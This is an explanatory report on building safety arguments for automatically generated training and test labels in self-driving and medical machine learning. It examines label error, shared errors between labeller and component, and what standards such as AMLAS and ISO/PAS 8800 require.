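# Assuring the safety of automatically generated labels from semi-supervised and unsupervised learning

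## What automatic labels are and why they need their own safety argument

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of written rules. For many tasks, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph from a car's camera, with a label, which is the answer the software should give for that input. The label may be a single word ("pedestrian"), a box around an object, the object's position and size in three dimensions, or the outline of a tumour on a scan. Engineers divide the labelled examples into a training set and a test set. In training, an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a model until its outputs match the training labels. In testing, engineers run the finished model on examples not used in training and count how often its outputs agree with the test labels. A wrong training label can push the model towards the wrong answer, and a wrong test label can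 make a right answer count as a mistake or a mistake count as right.

Labels usually come from paid human annotators, who are slow. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes three-dimensional labelling as still a manual, costly and complex bottleneck. An automatic label is one that software assigns without a person deciding that item. This software, called the labeller, may be a model, a set of rules, or a procedure that sorts data into groups. The trained component is the model that engineers train or test on the labels. Both are often neural networks, but usually only the trained component ends up in the vehicle, aircraft or medical device.

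### How software comes to assign a label

Semi-supervised learning means learning from a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one. Suppose people label 10,000 road images out of a million. Engineers train a model on the 10,000, run it on the rest, and treat its predictions as true labels, called pseudo-labels. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) traces the idea to a pattern-recognition machine that Scudder described in 1965. The method works only if the data meet certain conditions. A common one is the cluster assumption, which *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) describes as the expectation that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Where such a condition fails, adding unlabelled data can make the model worse. In a toy case in *Don't fear the unlabelled*, a network trained only on the labelled examples learned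 the true probabilities, while networks that also used the unlabelled ones underestimated them over part of the range.

Unsupervised labelling starts with no labelled examples and assigns labels from structure in the data. For example, a clustering procedure can cut brain scans that no radiologist has marked into patches, then group the patches by brightness and texture. If one group contains mostly bright, irregular patches, the developer may label every patch in it "lesion", even though nobody has looked at most of them.

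Weak supervision combines several easily obtained but error-prone rules or sources into one label. Martini gives an example from driving in *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Radar scans are hard for people to read, so the developers project camera and laser data onto them and use that data to label streets and objects. Martini notes that the labels are imperfect because the sensors never line up exactly.

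Many labellers also attach a confidence score to each label, a number meant to indicate how likely the label is to be correct. A developer can then accept the labels that score above some threshold and send the remaining items to people. The fraction of the pool that gets an automatic label is called the coverage.

### Present use

Self-driving companies routinely label data automatically. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the chipmaker Qualcomm, calls this process a data flywheel. Vehicles record data, models label the recordings, other software checks the labels, engineers train and release a new component, and the cases that component gets wrong go back for relabelling. The labelling models output three-dimensional objects, lanes, traffic lights, traffic signs and drivable space. The paper's examples of companies that run such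 pipelines or build tools for them include Tesla, Waymo, Rivian and NVIDIA.

These labellers run "offboard", on servers after the drive. Unlike a model in the car, they can use the whole recording, including what came after the moment being labelled, and they do not have to run in real time. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the design at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The labeller detects objects in each frame, links the detections into tracks, and then refines the box around each object using every laser point along its track. A parked van that is half hidden in one frame may be fully visible two seconds later, and the labeller can use both views.

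Waymo then used this design at scale. According to Waymo's description of its public data, the Motion Dataset holds 103,354 recorded segments with 10.8 million tracked objects, and a model trained on the company's Perception Dataset generated the three-dimensional boxes. The Perception Dataset now has 2,030 segments, about one-fiftieth as many as the automatically labelled Motion Dataset.

There is a strong economic case for automatic labels. In *MotionSync* (2026), a detector trained on automatic labels and a quarter of the human labels reached 96.9% of the score of one trained on all the human labels, using Waymo data. General-purpose vision models have made more automatic labels available, and *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) surveys several systems that use pseudo-labels from them. Some developers use automatic labels only as a first draft for human labellers.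 Others train on them directly, which *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* describes as an option where some loss of quality is acceptable.

*On Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fredriksson, 2025), a doctoral thesis with Ericsson and Saab as industrial partners, states that global companies have yet to incorporate semi-supervised learning. This probably conflicts less with the account above than it appears to, because Fredriksson studies algorithms that learn from labelled and unlabelled data, many of them known mainly from benchmarks, while the flywheel companies mostly train one large labeller and reuse its output. His partners also make telecoms and defence equipment, whereas all the industrial examples here come from road vehicles. Those examples don't show how common the practice is in aircraft or medical devices.

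### A pool of a million crops

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 image crops (small pictures cut from road footage), and 20,000 of them show pedestrians. A labeller marks each crop "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". It wrongly marks 1,000 of the pedestrian crops "no pedestrian" and makes no other error.

Of the million labels, 999,000 (99.9%) are correct. But the 1,000 wrong labels are all missed pedestrians, out of 20,000 pedestrians in total, so 5% of the pedestrians are missing from the data.

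The two figures differ so much because 980,000 of the crops contain no pedestrian, and the labeller is counted as correct on every one of them. A labeller that marked every crop "no pedestrian" would be 98% accurate. Fredriksson reports that some semi-supervised methods can label data with an accuracy above 90%. On this pool, a labeller could reach that accuracy without labelling a single pedestrian.

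It is more useful to measure precision and recall separately. Precision is the fraction of the "pedestrian" labels that are right, here 19,000 out of 19,000, or 100%. Recall is the fraction of real pedestrians that got the label, here 19,000 out of 20,000, or 95%. Perfect precision with imperfect recall is a simplification, but developers push real labellers towards it whenever they insist on confident labels. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) measured this trade-off on a collection of everyday photographs. Raising one labeller's confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased precision from 0.59 to 0.94 but reduced recall from 0.89 to 0.56, leaving nearly half of the objects unlabelled.

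*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the car-parts maker Bosch, describes how a weakness in a neural network becomes a danger on the road. The weakness has no effect until some condition triggers it. The network then gives a wrong output, which may lead the vehicle to do something hazardous. The paper lists poor labels as one source of such weaknesses. In the example, the component has seen 1,000 pedestrians labelled "no pedestrian". If those pedestrians have something in common, that shared feature is the trigger. Otherwise the effect may be slight, and according to the paper, a little label noise in training can even help a network generalise.

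### Hand labels are imperfect too

Human labels also contain errors, so it would be unfair to expect automatic labels to be free of them. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators go over four widely used image collections again. Experts then examined a sample of 500 or 600 images from each. In these samples, the original labels lacked 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes (street scenes), 13.1% in COCO and 18.6% in Pascal VOC (both everyday photographs), and 41.5% in KITTI (driving scenes).

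The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original labellers had marked "don't care", and many of the other objects are tiny. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to most annotators, the missing boxes came to 2.4% of the original number of labels.

The closest comparison for pedestrians is an earlier study by largely the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025). It examined 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian labels and found 384 errors: 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with a badly placed box. The number of unlabelled pedestrians again depends on the criteria, from 42 on the strictest to 683 on the loosest. Human labellers missed about 4.5% of pedestrians on the strictest criteria, close to the one in twenty in the example, and over 40% on the loosest.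 So an automatic labeller that misses one pedestrian in twenty might be no worse than the people it replaces.

Other audits of the same dataset suggest less serious problems. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a manual correction of 97 KITTI images that added 430 boxes, 425 for cars and only 3 for pedestrians. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mercedes-Benz, excluded heavily hidden objects and found 39 previously unknown errors. The audits' totals are hard to combine because they count different objects and use different search methods. They do show that a widely used hand-labelled dataset can keep thousands of debatable omissions for more than a decade.

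People also disagree about what the right label is. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed practitioners from six companies and four research organisations that work on automated driving. Their interviewees could not always say whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Annotators interpreted an instruction to mark only the visible part of an object in different ways. Where tight budgets halved the rate of manual review, misclassifications also stayed in the unchecked data.

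In a comparison by Qi and colleagues, Waymo's automatic labels were on par with human labels or slightly better. Waymo was testing its own system on selected segments, but the result is enough to rule out the assumption that human labels are always better.

### Why the argument for hand labels does not carry over

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The use includes an operating domain, which is the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A safety case for a trained component has to cover its labels. Abrecht and colleagues ask for attention to label quality whatever the source, including human annotation, sensors, algorithms and pseudo-labels. Although the requirement is the same for all of them, automatic labels need their own argument because the evidence that supports a claim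 about hand labels is mostly missing for automatic ones, or means something different.

First, most automatic labels have no true label to be checked against, because no person looks at most of the items. In the example, the 1,000 missed pedestrians sit among 981,000 crops marked "no pedestrian", and the developer has no list of which they are. Developers have only a small set of reference labels, usually from an expert or a better sensor, which they treat as true when checking. Waymo's download page, for instance, describes a set of pedestrian body-joint positions as auto-labelled without comprehensive human verification and checked using sparse human-verified labels. Even a careful check may leave out the error that matters. For *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026), a person judged about 4,000 automatically labelled objects in 100 images and found 71.8% correct,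 or 82% on the driving images. These figures measure only precision, because objects the labeller missed were never judged. The labeller in the running example would get a perfect score on a check of this design. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) says it is unclear whether anyone can trust datasets labelled this way, since the models behind the labels can be wrong.

The errors also tend to be systematic, recurring under the same conditions instead of scattering at random. *BeyondSight* (2026), which generates labels for road users while they are hidden from the sensors, reports an average position error of 0.05 metres for stationary objects and about 1 metre for objects moving in a straight line. The average is 0.14 metres for objects hidden for up to two seconds and 1.11 metres for those hidden for four to six seconds. Errors also grow with distance, as *Drones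 as Annotators* (2026) points out, because fewer laser pulses come back from far objects and the camera has fewer pixels for them. Unfamiliar data is another such condition. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* found the widest gap between training on automatic labels and training on human ones in its driving dataset, and attributes this to driving viewpoints being unusual in the labellers' training data.

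Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 pedestrians in the example appear in night images, and that all 1,000 missed pedestrians are among them. The labels are still 99.9% correct and still identify 95% of the pedestrians. But half of the pedestrians at night are now labelled "no pedestrian", so a component trained on these labels is trained to ignore pedestrians at night as often as to react to them.

Human errors also follow a pattern. Penquitt and colleagues found that people mostly miss small, hidden or crowded objects, much as automatic labellers do. But disagreement between people can show where a label is doubtful. In the study's re-annotation, at least 11 people judged each object, and their answers varied where the object was ambiguous. A fixed automatic labeller normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same crop, so running it 11 times adds no information.

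Scale makes this worse, because one fault repeats across the whole pool. A careless annotator spoils only their own batch, but a labeller that fails on people with umbrellas fails on them in every city and every month of the data, and collecting more data adds more copies of the error. In Waymo's Motion Dataset, one model produced the boxes for 10.8 million objects. Engineers can correct a faulty labeller and run it again over all the data, but only if they find the fault. By contrast, one of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees said that repairing poor human annotation costs three times as much as doing it properly at the start.

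Another problem arises when the same labeller supplies both the training labels and the test labels. The component learns to ignore the pedestrians that the labeller missed. The test labels omit the same kind of pedestrian, so ignoring one counts as correct, and a better component that detected them would be marked as raising false alarms and score lower. This is a shared error, one that the labeller and the component make on the same items, and a larger test set with labels from the same source does not remove it. Qi and colleagues proposed from the start that offboard labels could be used to supervise or evaluate other modules. In Waymo's Motion Dataset, the training and test data appear to share a labeller, since the documentation refers to hidden "ground truth" in the test set and Waymo describes a single model as the source of the dataset's boxes. Waymo offers the dataset for research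 only and prohibits using it to evaluate any vehicle's real performance, so the arrangement is easier to justify there than in a manufacturer's safety case.

Engineers already guard against a related problem called leakage, where nearly identical images end up in both the training and the test set. Abrecht and colleagues warn that leakage makes the test result unreliable. The standard remedy is to keep such images apart, for example by assigning each city to only one set. This doesn't help when the same labeller labels both sets, because it can make the same errors in each, even if the images come from different cities.

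Finally, the labeller is usually itself a learned model. If a learned model needs assurance before anyone relies on it, so does the labeller, and so does whatever labelled the labeller's training data, a chain that could continue indefinitely. Waymo (2021) stated that it had trained its offboard labeller on perception data it had already released, so trust in the motion labels rests partly on trust in the perception labels. Automatic checks can add more models that need assurance. The flywheel that Abbaspour and colleagues describe includes automated checks on the annotations, and in Vasa and colleagues' system one neural network proposes suspicious labels while a second, which handles both images and text, decides whether they are wrong. Each of these models may fail in the dark or at a distance, as the labeller does.

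The regress has to stop at evidence that does not come from another model of the same kind, which in practice means reference labels from people or a better sensor. These labels can contain errors, as the KITTI audits suggest they will, but they have to be independent enough of the labeller that their errors fall on different items. In the running example, a reviewer who misses one pedestrian in twenty can still find nearly all of the labeller's 1,000 misses if the reviewer misses different pedestrians. A reviewer who fails on the same night images would find almost none of them.

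## What safety standards and guidance ask of labels

A safety case starts from a claim about a whole system, for instance that a car is acceptably safe on a stated set of roads. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test report. They often draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it and to the assumptions it depends on.

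For a learned component, safety requirements are eventually broken down far enough to cover the labels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, has six stages: setting the scope, writing the component's safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The model must therefore draw no box that is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. If the component has to place pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, annotators also need a rule for which part of a pedestrian counts as the position. AMLAS gives the part closest to the roadway as an example.

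The safety argument relies on labels again at testing. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, gives the example of a detector that must find stop signs in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres. Engineers check this using test labels that record which frames contain a sign. In the running example, a component that finds exactly the 19,000 labelled pedestrians has a recall of 100% against the labels, although its real recall is 95%. If the requirement were 97%, the component would pass the test but fail to meet the requirement.

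### Data requirements in AMLAS

AMLAS requires developers to consider four properties of their data. Relevant data match the operating domain, so a developer of a car component would leave out aerial views of roads. Complete data cover the conditions the component will meet, such as every time of day and kind of street lighting. Balanced data contain enough of each class and each important feature. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Accurate data have labels and other values that are correct.

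The four properties come from an earlier survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), which shares two authors with AMLAS. The survey found few methods that support accuracy, and it mentioned labelling only as a manual step. AMLAS covers accuracy in more detail, but still omits it from the sentence that introduces data validation, which lists relevance, completeness and balance. A later paragraph does cover accuracy.

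Only accuracy is directly about labels, but developers often use the labels to check balance and completeness too. If all the misses in the running example are at night, a developer who counts labels will find only 1,000 of the 2,000 night pedestrians and may decide to collect more night footage. The same labeller will miss half the pedestrians in the new footage as well.

A developer who follows the data stage produces a set of documents and datasets:

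- the data requirements, with a report that justifies them
- three datasets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification
- a log of the decisions made in collecting, processing and augmenting the data
- the results of validating the data against the requirements
- a data argument that ties all of these together.

Hawkins and colleagues list three sources of evidence for accuracy, which a developer can combine. The developer can analyse the labelling process, for example a rule that at least three people must agree on the label for each satellite image. Experts can check a subset of the data. The developer can also use diverse data sources, such as several earthquake sensors in different places, so that a fault in one does not affect all the data.

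Experts can check automatic labels much as they check hand labels, but the agreement rule doesn't carry over, because running one labeller three times adds no information. Using three different labellers would help only to the extent that they make different errors. Even when the labellers are people, how they reach agreement matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors after the developers replaced the majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

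AMLAS states that its primary focus is offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples before deployment. Components trained on automatic labels can fall within this focus, because they also learn from labelled examples and may never change after release. AMLAS covers the source of the labels in less detail. Its examples of labelling involve people, mostly clinicians, and Paterson and colleagues describe labelling as typically manual.

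AMLAS accepts some values that software fills in. In one example, a developer estimates missing blood pressure readings from patients' ages. In another, the developer rotates chest X-rays to make new training images, and each new image inherits the label of the original. Both cases call for a written rationale in the data log. These examples give only weak support for treating a learned labeller's output the same way. An X-ray rotated by 10 degrees still shows the same disease, so the inherited label is as good as the original, but a pseudo-label is a new prediction about an image that nobody has examined.

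AMLAS does not set an acceptable rate of label error. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require every box to contain the entire sign, including any hidden part. Their evidence is that staff were trained before they began and that someone checked a random sample of the boxes. They do not give the size of the sample or how many bad boxes they would have accepted. The requirement also does not cover signs with no box. If the labeller in the running example drew boxes, it could satisfy a requirement like this with 19,000 perfect boxes while missing 1,000 pedestrians.

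### Standards for vehicles, medical devices and data quality

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that it treats a dataset much as engineers treat safety-related software, with a lifecycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Labelling is part of implementation. The specification names nine dataset properties, including accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence and traceability, and recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation.

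Abbaspour and colleagues discuss HAZOP as one method for this analysis. A team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design and asks what would follow. For an automatic labeller, one obvious case is "no label at night". The team can think of this case before anyone has collected reference labels, so HAZOP helps them decide where to check, but it does not measure how often the error occurs.

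Abbaspour and colleagues' examples of dataset requirements are easy to verify but do little to catch wrong labels. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails this test. The pool of a million crops would pass a test of the same form, because every crop has a label, including the 1,000 wrong ones. Another requirement excludes pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden. In one of its test cases, the recorded figure is exactly 70% but the annotator determined it wrongly, so the case correctly fails. However, the tester must already know that the annotation is wrong to reach this result. The figures of 10,000 and 70% illustrate the method and are not limits on label error.

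The paper also rates public datasets against the nine properties. In its ratings, KITTI explicitly addresses correctness and partly addresses accuracy and completeness. Penquitt and colleagues nevertheless found hundreds of label errors in KITTI, so a dataset can evidently address a property in this sense without achieving it. Assessors therefore need error counts as well as a description of the process.

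For medical devices, the closest document is *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC PAS 63621), which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in March 2026. Specifications of this type lapse after four years. The document covers data used to train, test or validate a model in a medical device. It defines annotation as attaching descriptive information to data, without specifying whether a person or a program does it. The definition therefore includes automatic labels but does not single them out.

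The specification names semi-supervised learning. Where it applies, the manufacturer's data requirements must cover the quality of the metadata (descriptive information about the data), the balance of labels between categories and the distribution of the data that have no metadata. The distribution matters because semi-supervised methods can go wrong when the labelled and unlabelled sets differ, for example when a small labelled set comes from one hospital and a large unlabelled set comes from ten others.

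Under the IEC specification, the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria and must choose the methods for checking them and explain that choice. If a dataset fails, the manufacturer must analyse whether the fault lies in the data or in the process that produced them. A note adds that all datasets, including training datasets, need verification before use. A manufacturer therefore can't leave training labels unchecked on the grounds that a later test will expose any problem.

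ISO/IEC 5259-4, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is a data-quality standard that is not specific to safety. It was published in July 2024, and the European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in May 2025. It covers supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. The final draft had a clause on labelling, which ran from specifications and participants' roles to checking and revising the results, and a separate clause of only about a page on semi-supervised learning.

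The standard mentions unsupervised learning, which ordinarily means that a model learns without labels. Unsupervised labelling is different because it produces labels, on which another model may then train. The standard's scope places labelling under supervised learning, so a developer who clusters brain scans, names the clusters and trains a detector on those names would have to combine the guidance for supervised and unsupervised learning. The scope also describes the content as general organisational approaches for organisations of any type or size, so the standard is unlikely to set an error limit for labels of pedestrians or tumours.

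AMLAS covers only the learned component, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend using it alongside wider guidance, including SCSC-153A from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, which has since issued a successor, SCSC-153B. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published concept papers on machine learning, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A safety argument built for a car or a medical device may not meet aviation standards and guidance for an aircraft component.

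### An argument for automatic labels

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an argument that developers could use for automatic labels. Its example is a driverless regional train whose model marks the track pixels in camera images. The paper lists known weaknesses of machine learning, including inaccurate labels, and turns each into goals with requirements that an assessor can answer with yes or no. The three goals for inaccurate labels are a labelling process that ensures accurate labels, an empirical check of how accurate the labels are and how that accuracy affects the model, and automatic detection and reasonable resolution of wrong labels.

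If software assigns the labels, the paper requires the developer to rigorously evaluate the software's performance against the rules in the labelling guidelines. The next requirements are better suited to human annotators. One calls for a process that adheres to quality guidelines, and another calls for a test of the annotators' knowledge of those guidelines, which does not help when a neural network assigns the labels.

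With two additions, the three goals can serve as the skeleton of an argument for automatic labels. The top claim is that the labels are good enough to train or test a particular component for a stated use and operating domain. Five claims support it:

1. The definition of a correct label, and the amount of error allowed, follow from the component's safety requirements.
2. The labelling process is sound, and the labeller performs well enough in each condition that matters.
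3. The developer has measured the remaining label error and its effect on the component.
4. The developer looks for wrong labels and resolves them without damaging the dataset.
5. The evidence for these claims, and the labels used for final testing, are independent of the labeller.

The first claim comes from AMLAS, and claims 2 to 4 adapt the goals of Schnitzer and colleagues. The independence claim guards against shared errors.

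Automatic labelling makes little difference to the definition of a correct label, and may even help in applying it consistently. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that one annotator may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track. A single automatic labeller will not switch between these interpretations, but it can apply the wrong one to the whole dataset, so someone has to compare its output with the written definition. Deciding how much error to allow is a harder problem, but it is just as hard for hand labels.

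Automatic labelling removes much of the usual evidence that a labelling process is sound. Developers can cite the training, competence tests and independent review of human annotators, and an assessor will have some idea of what a trained person can do. Assessors have no comparable background knowledge of a new automatic labeller, so the developer has to test it against reference labels and report separate results for night, distance, crowding and any other conditions that the safety requirements make important. The developer may also have to qualify the labeller as a software tool. An assessor can at least read the rules of a rule-based labeller, though a readable rule may still fail on real images.

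Measuring the remaining error is harder than the paper's requirements suggest. One requires a human inspector to review more than x% of the labels, without specifying x, and a report proving that the review took place is enough to satisfy it. Suppose x is 1 and the inspector reviews just over 10,000 of the million crops at random. The sample will contain about 200 pedestrians and about 10 of the labeller's misses. The developer meets the requirement whether the inspector finds 10 errors or 1,000, because it only specifies how many labels to check. A useful version would also set separate limits on the number of errors found for pedestrians and for each important condition.

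To measure the effect on the component, Schnitzer and colleagues propose training the same kind of model twice, on accurate labels and on labels with deliberate errors. The developer evaluates both models on an independent test set with accurate labels and requires that

|P(accurate) − P(inaccurate)| ≤ ε,

where P is the performance of each model and ε is a limit fixed beforehand. This is a sensible experiment, since it tests the thing that matters for safety. It also has the advantage that the developer controls which errors go in.

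For automatic labels, the experiment is informative only if the deliberate errors resemble the real ones. Removing the labels of 1,000 pedestrians at random leaves about 95% of pedestrians labelled in every condition. The labeller in the night version of the example misses half of the pedestrians at night and none in daylight. A model may learn something quite different from these errors, and the developer can imitate them only after finding the pattern.

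Average recall can also hide a large drop in one condition. Suppose night pedestrians make up a tenth of all pedestrians in the test set, as they do in the pool. The model trained on accurate labels finds 90% of pedestrians in every condition, while the model trained on the generated labels finds 90% by day but only 50% at night. The second model's overall recall is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, a drop of 4 percentage points. If the limit ε is 5 points, the labels pass even though the second model misses half of the pedestrians at night. The developer therefore has to apply the limit to each condition separately.

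Another obstacle is that a full-scale experiment needs accurate labels for the whole training set, and a developer who had those would have no reason to use automatic ones. A smaller experiment on hand-labelled data is more realistic, but the developer then has to argue that the result also holds for the large pool. Schnitzer and colleagues already require the two models to be trained with the same setup as the model in actual use, and the datasets to be similar in other respects, such as weather. They present the requirements as an illustration and do not claim that these metrics are sufficient evidence.

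For detecting errors, the paper suggests confident learning, which uses a model's predictions to estimate which labels are wrong. With hand labels, this compares a model's predictions with a person's labels. With automatic labels, it may compare two models that learned from similar data and fail on the same night images. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on the choice of the independent model. It also lets the developer correct or exclude suspicious images. Correction is safer because the suspicious images are likely to be the difficult ones, and excluding them may leave a dataset with accurate labels but very few pedestrians at night.

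The largest gap in the existing guidance concerns independence. AMLAS requires verification to be sufficiently independent of development. It suggests that development and verification data might come from different hospitals, that separate engineers or organisations might do the work, and that developers should not see the verification data. In Abbaspour and colleagues' account of ISO/PAS 8800, independence means preventing leakage between datasets. A manufacturer could satisfy all of this with two teams in different cities, yet have both teams use the same labeller. An assessor might reasonably reject that arrangement under the general requirement in AMLAS, but these examples would not make the problem obvious.

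The simplest way to support the claim of independence is to use automatic labels only for training and have people, or a better sensor, label the verification data. Paterson and colleagues allow verification data to be unbalanced and incomplete, as long as they are accurate and relevant, so this set can be small and concentrate on difficult cases. A component that has learned to ignore pedestrians at night will then fail the test.

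This reduces the reliance on the training labels, but only for conditions that appear often enough in the verification data. A random set of 10,000 crops from the pool would include about 20 pedestrians at night. To get more, the developer has to search the pool, and the quick way is to select night crops that the labeller has marked "pedestrian". That search returns only the pedestrians that the labeller found. If the component has learned to make the same errors as the labeller, it will still do well on these crops, even though people have checked every label in the set.

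## Setting a tolerable label error for training and for testing

The existing guidance leaves the developer to work out the acceptable amount of label error from what the trained component must do. Training labels and test labels need different limits. A component can learn the right behaviour from partly wrong training labels, and a good test will show whether it has, but wrong test labels make the test itself less reliable.

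### From a safety requirement to a label requirement

Suppose the component in the running example may miss at most 5% of pedestrians by day and at most 5% at night. The label requirement has to cover the same mistake (an unlabelled pedestrian) in the same two conditions. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it counts every kind of error equally. To guarantee through accuracy alone that no more than 60 of the 2,000 night pedestrians go unlabelled, the developer would have to demand 99.994% across the million labels, because 61 errors could all be unlabelled night pedestrians. A labeller could then fail by making a hundred mistakes on empty daytime crops, even if it labelled every pedestrian.

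Box labels need limits on several kinds of error. A missing box can train the component to overlook a person, and a misplaced one can train it to misjudge where the person is. A box around nothing may lead to braking for no reason, and a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian may cause the car to predict the wrong speed. The most common error depends on which objects are counted. Penquitt and colleagues found that missing boxes far outnumbered misplaced ones across all objects in KITTI. Among large, clear objects, however, misplaced boxes came to 5.5% of the original labels, more than twice the figure for missing boxes. Wrong classes came to 1.2%. A developer who limits only missing boxes could therefore overlook the most frequent error on nearby objects.

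It can be hard to guess which conditions need their own limit. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated the boxes in 10 sequences from each of three datasets and found original boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. A rotating laser scanner takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, but every box in the sweep gets the same timestamp. A car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time, so a box that fits the laser points exactly may still be in the wrong place for its timestamp. The error grew with the object's speed but did not correlate with its distance from the vehicle, so a developer who had set separate limits for near and far objects, which seems a natural choice, would have missed the pattern.

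The same labelling procedure can also be accurate enough for one class but not for another. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres during a sweep. If the component has to place pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, this timing error is less than a third of the allowance. For a lorry on a motorway, the error could be several times the allowance.

Rare conditions need their own limits because safety engineers count severity as part of risk, whereas ordinary training and average test scores give every item equal weight. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity. Pedestrians at night are only a tenth of the pedestrians in the pool, but a pedestrian the system misses at night may be at least as likely to die as one it misses by day.

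It is best to write all this down before labelling begins, though this may not be normal practice. In interviews by Saeeda and colleagues, one practitioner described setting annotation requirements as mostly ad hoc, with the requirements changing as the data came in. Another described sending finished batches back because the team needed to add a property. With automatic labels, a late change takes less work because the developer can rerun the labeller. But the developer also has to redo any reference labels made under the old definition, or the check will measure error against that definition instead of the new one.

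### How wrong training labels affect the component

Many researchers believe that neural networks tolerate random label errors but learn systematic ones. Schnitzer and colleagues cite this view as a reason to eliminate systematic errors and control random ones. However, they call the exact effect of wrong labels an open problem.

"Random" can mean several things. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) calls label noise symmetric if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, and asymmetric if it tends to be one particular class. Errors can also depend on the item itself. For example, *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) notes that small vessels are more likely than large ones to be mislabelled as buoys. In the running example, the labeller's errors are far from symmetric, because only pedestrians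 lose their labels. If all its misses are at night, its errors also depend on the item.

A simple calculation makes the common view plausible. Classifiers usually learn to output a probability for each label. With enough data, this probability approaches the share of that label among items that look alike to the network. If the 1,000 missed pedestrians are scattered at random, 95% of the labels for any kind of pedestrian are right. The network's score for a clearly visible pedestrian then tends towards 0.95, well above a threshold of 0.5, so the component still detects the person.

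If all 1,000 wrong labels are for pedestrians at night, only half of the labels for night pedestrians are right, and the score tends towards 0.5, where small differences decide the outcome. If they are exactly the labels for night pedestrians in dark clothing, every label for that group is wrong and the score tends towards zero. The pool contains 1,000 wrong labels in all three cases, but an idealised learner's score depends on the share of wrong labels within a group of items that it cannot tell apart.

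This also explains some high tolerances for noise. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports an experiment with a model that had learned to add numbers of up to 18 digits, partly from its own answers. In a further round of training on 19-digit numbers, the experimenters replaced some of the correct answers with random numbers of the same length. Performance held up even with 80% of the answers replaced. The remaining 20% all followed one rule, while the wrong answers were scattered over a huge number of possibilities, so no wrong answer was common enough to outweigh the right one. In a two-class task, a wrong label can only be the other class, so an idealised learner fails once more than half of the labels in a group are wrong. The 80% figure is therefore of little use for setting a tolerable error for pedestrian labels.

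In the same experiments, errors in the model's self-generated answers did more harm than random errors in data of similar accuracy. Arithmetic is very different from road images, but this result is a reason not to justify pseudo-labels with a noise tolerance measured on random errors.

In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic label errors. They used 80% of a set of 500 heart ultrasound images to train a standard network that outlines three heart structures. They damaged some of the labels by leaving part of a structure unlabelled, distorting its boundary, or merging it with another structure. Random errors could affect any structure, while systematic errors were the same each time, such as always marking the heart muscle as part of the left ventricle.

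Random errors had little effect on the final network. Systematic errors, especially shrunken boundaries and merged structures, did more damage, but the network still tolerated moderate levels of them (up to 50%, according to the study).

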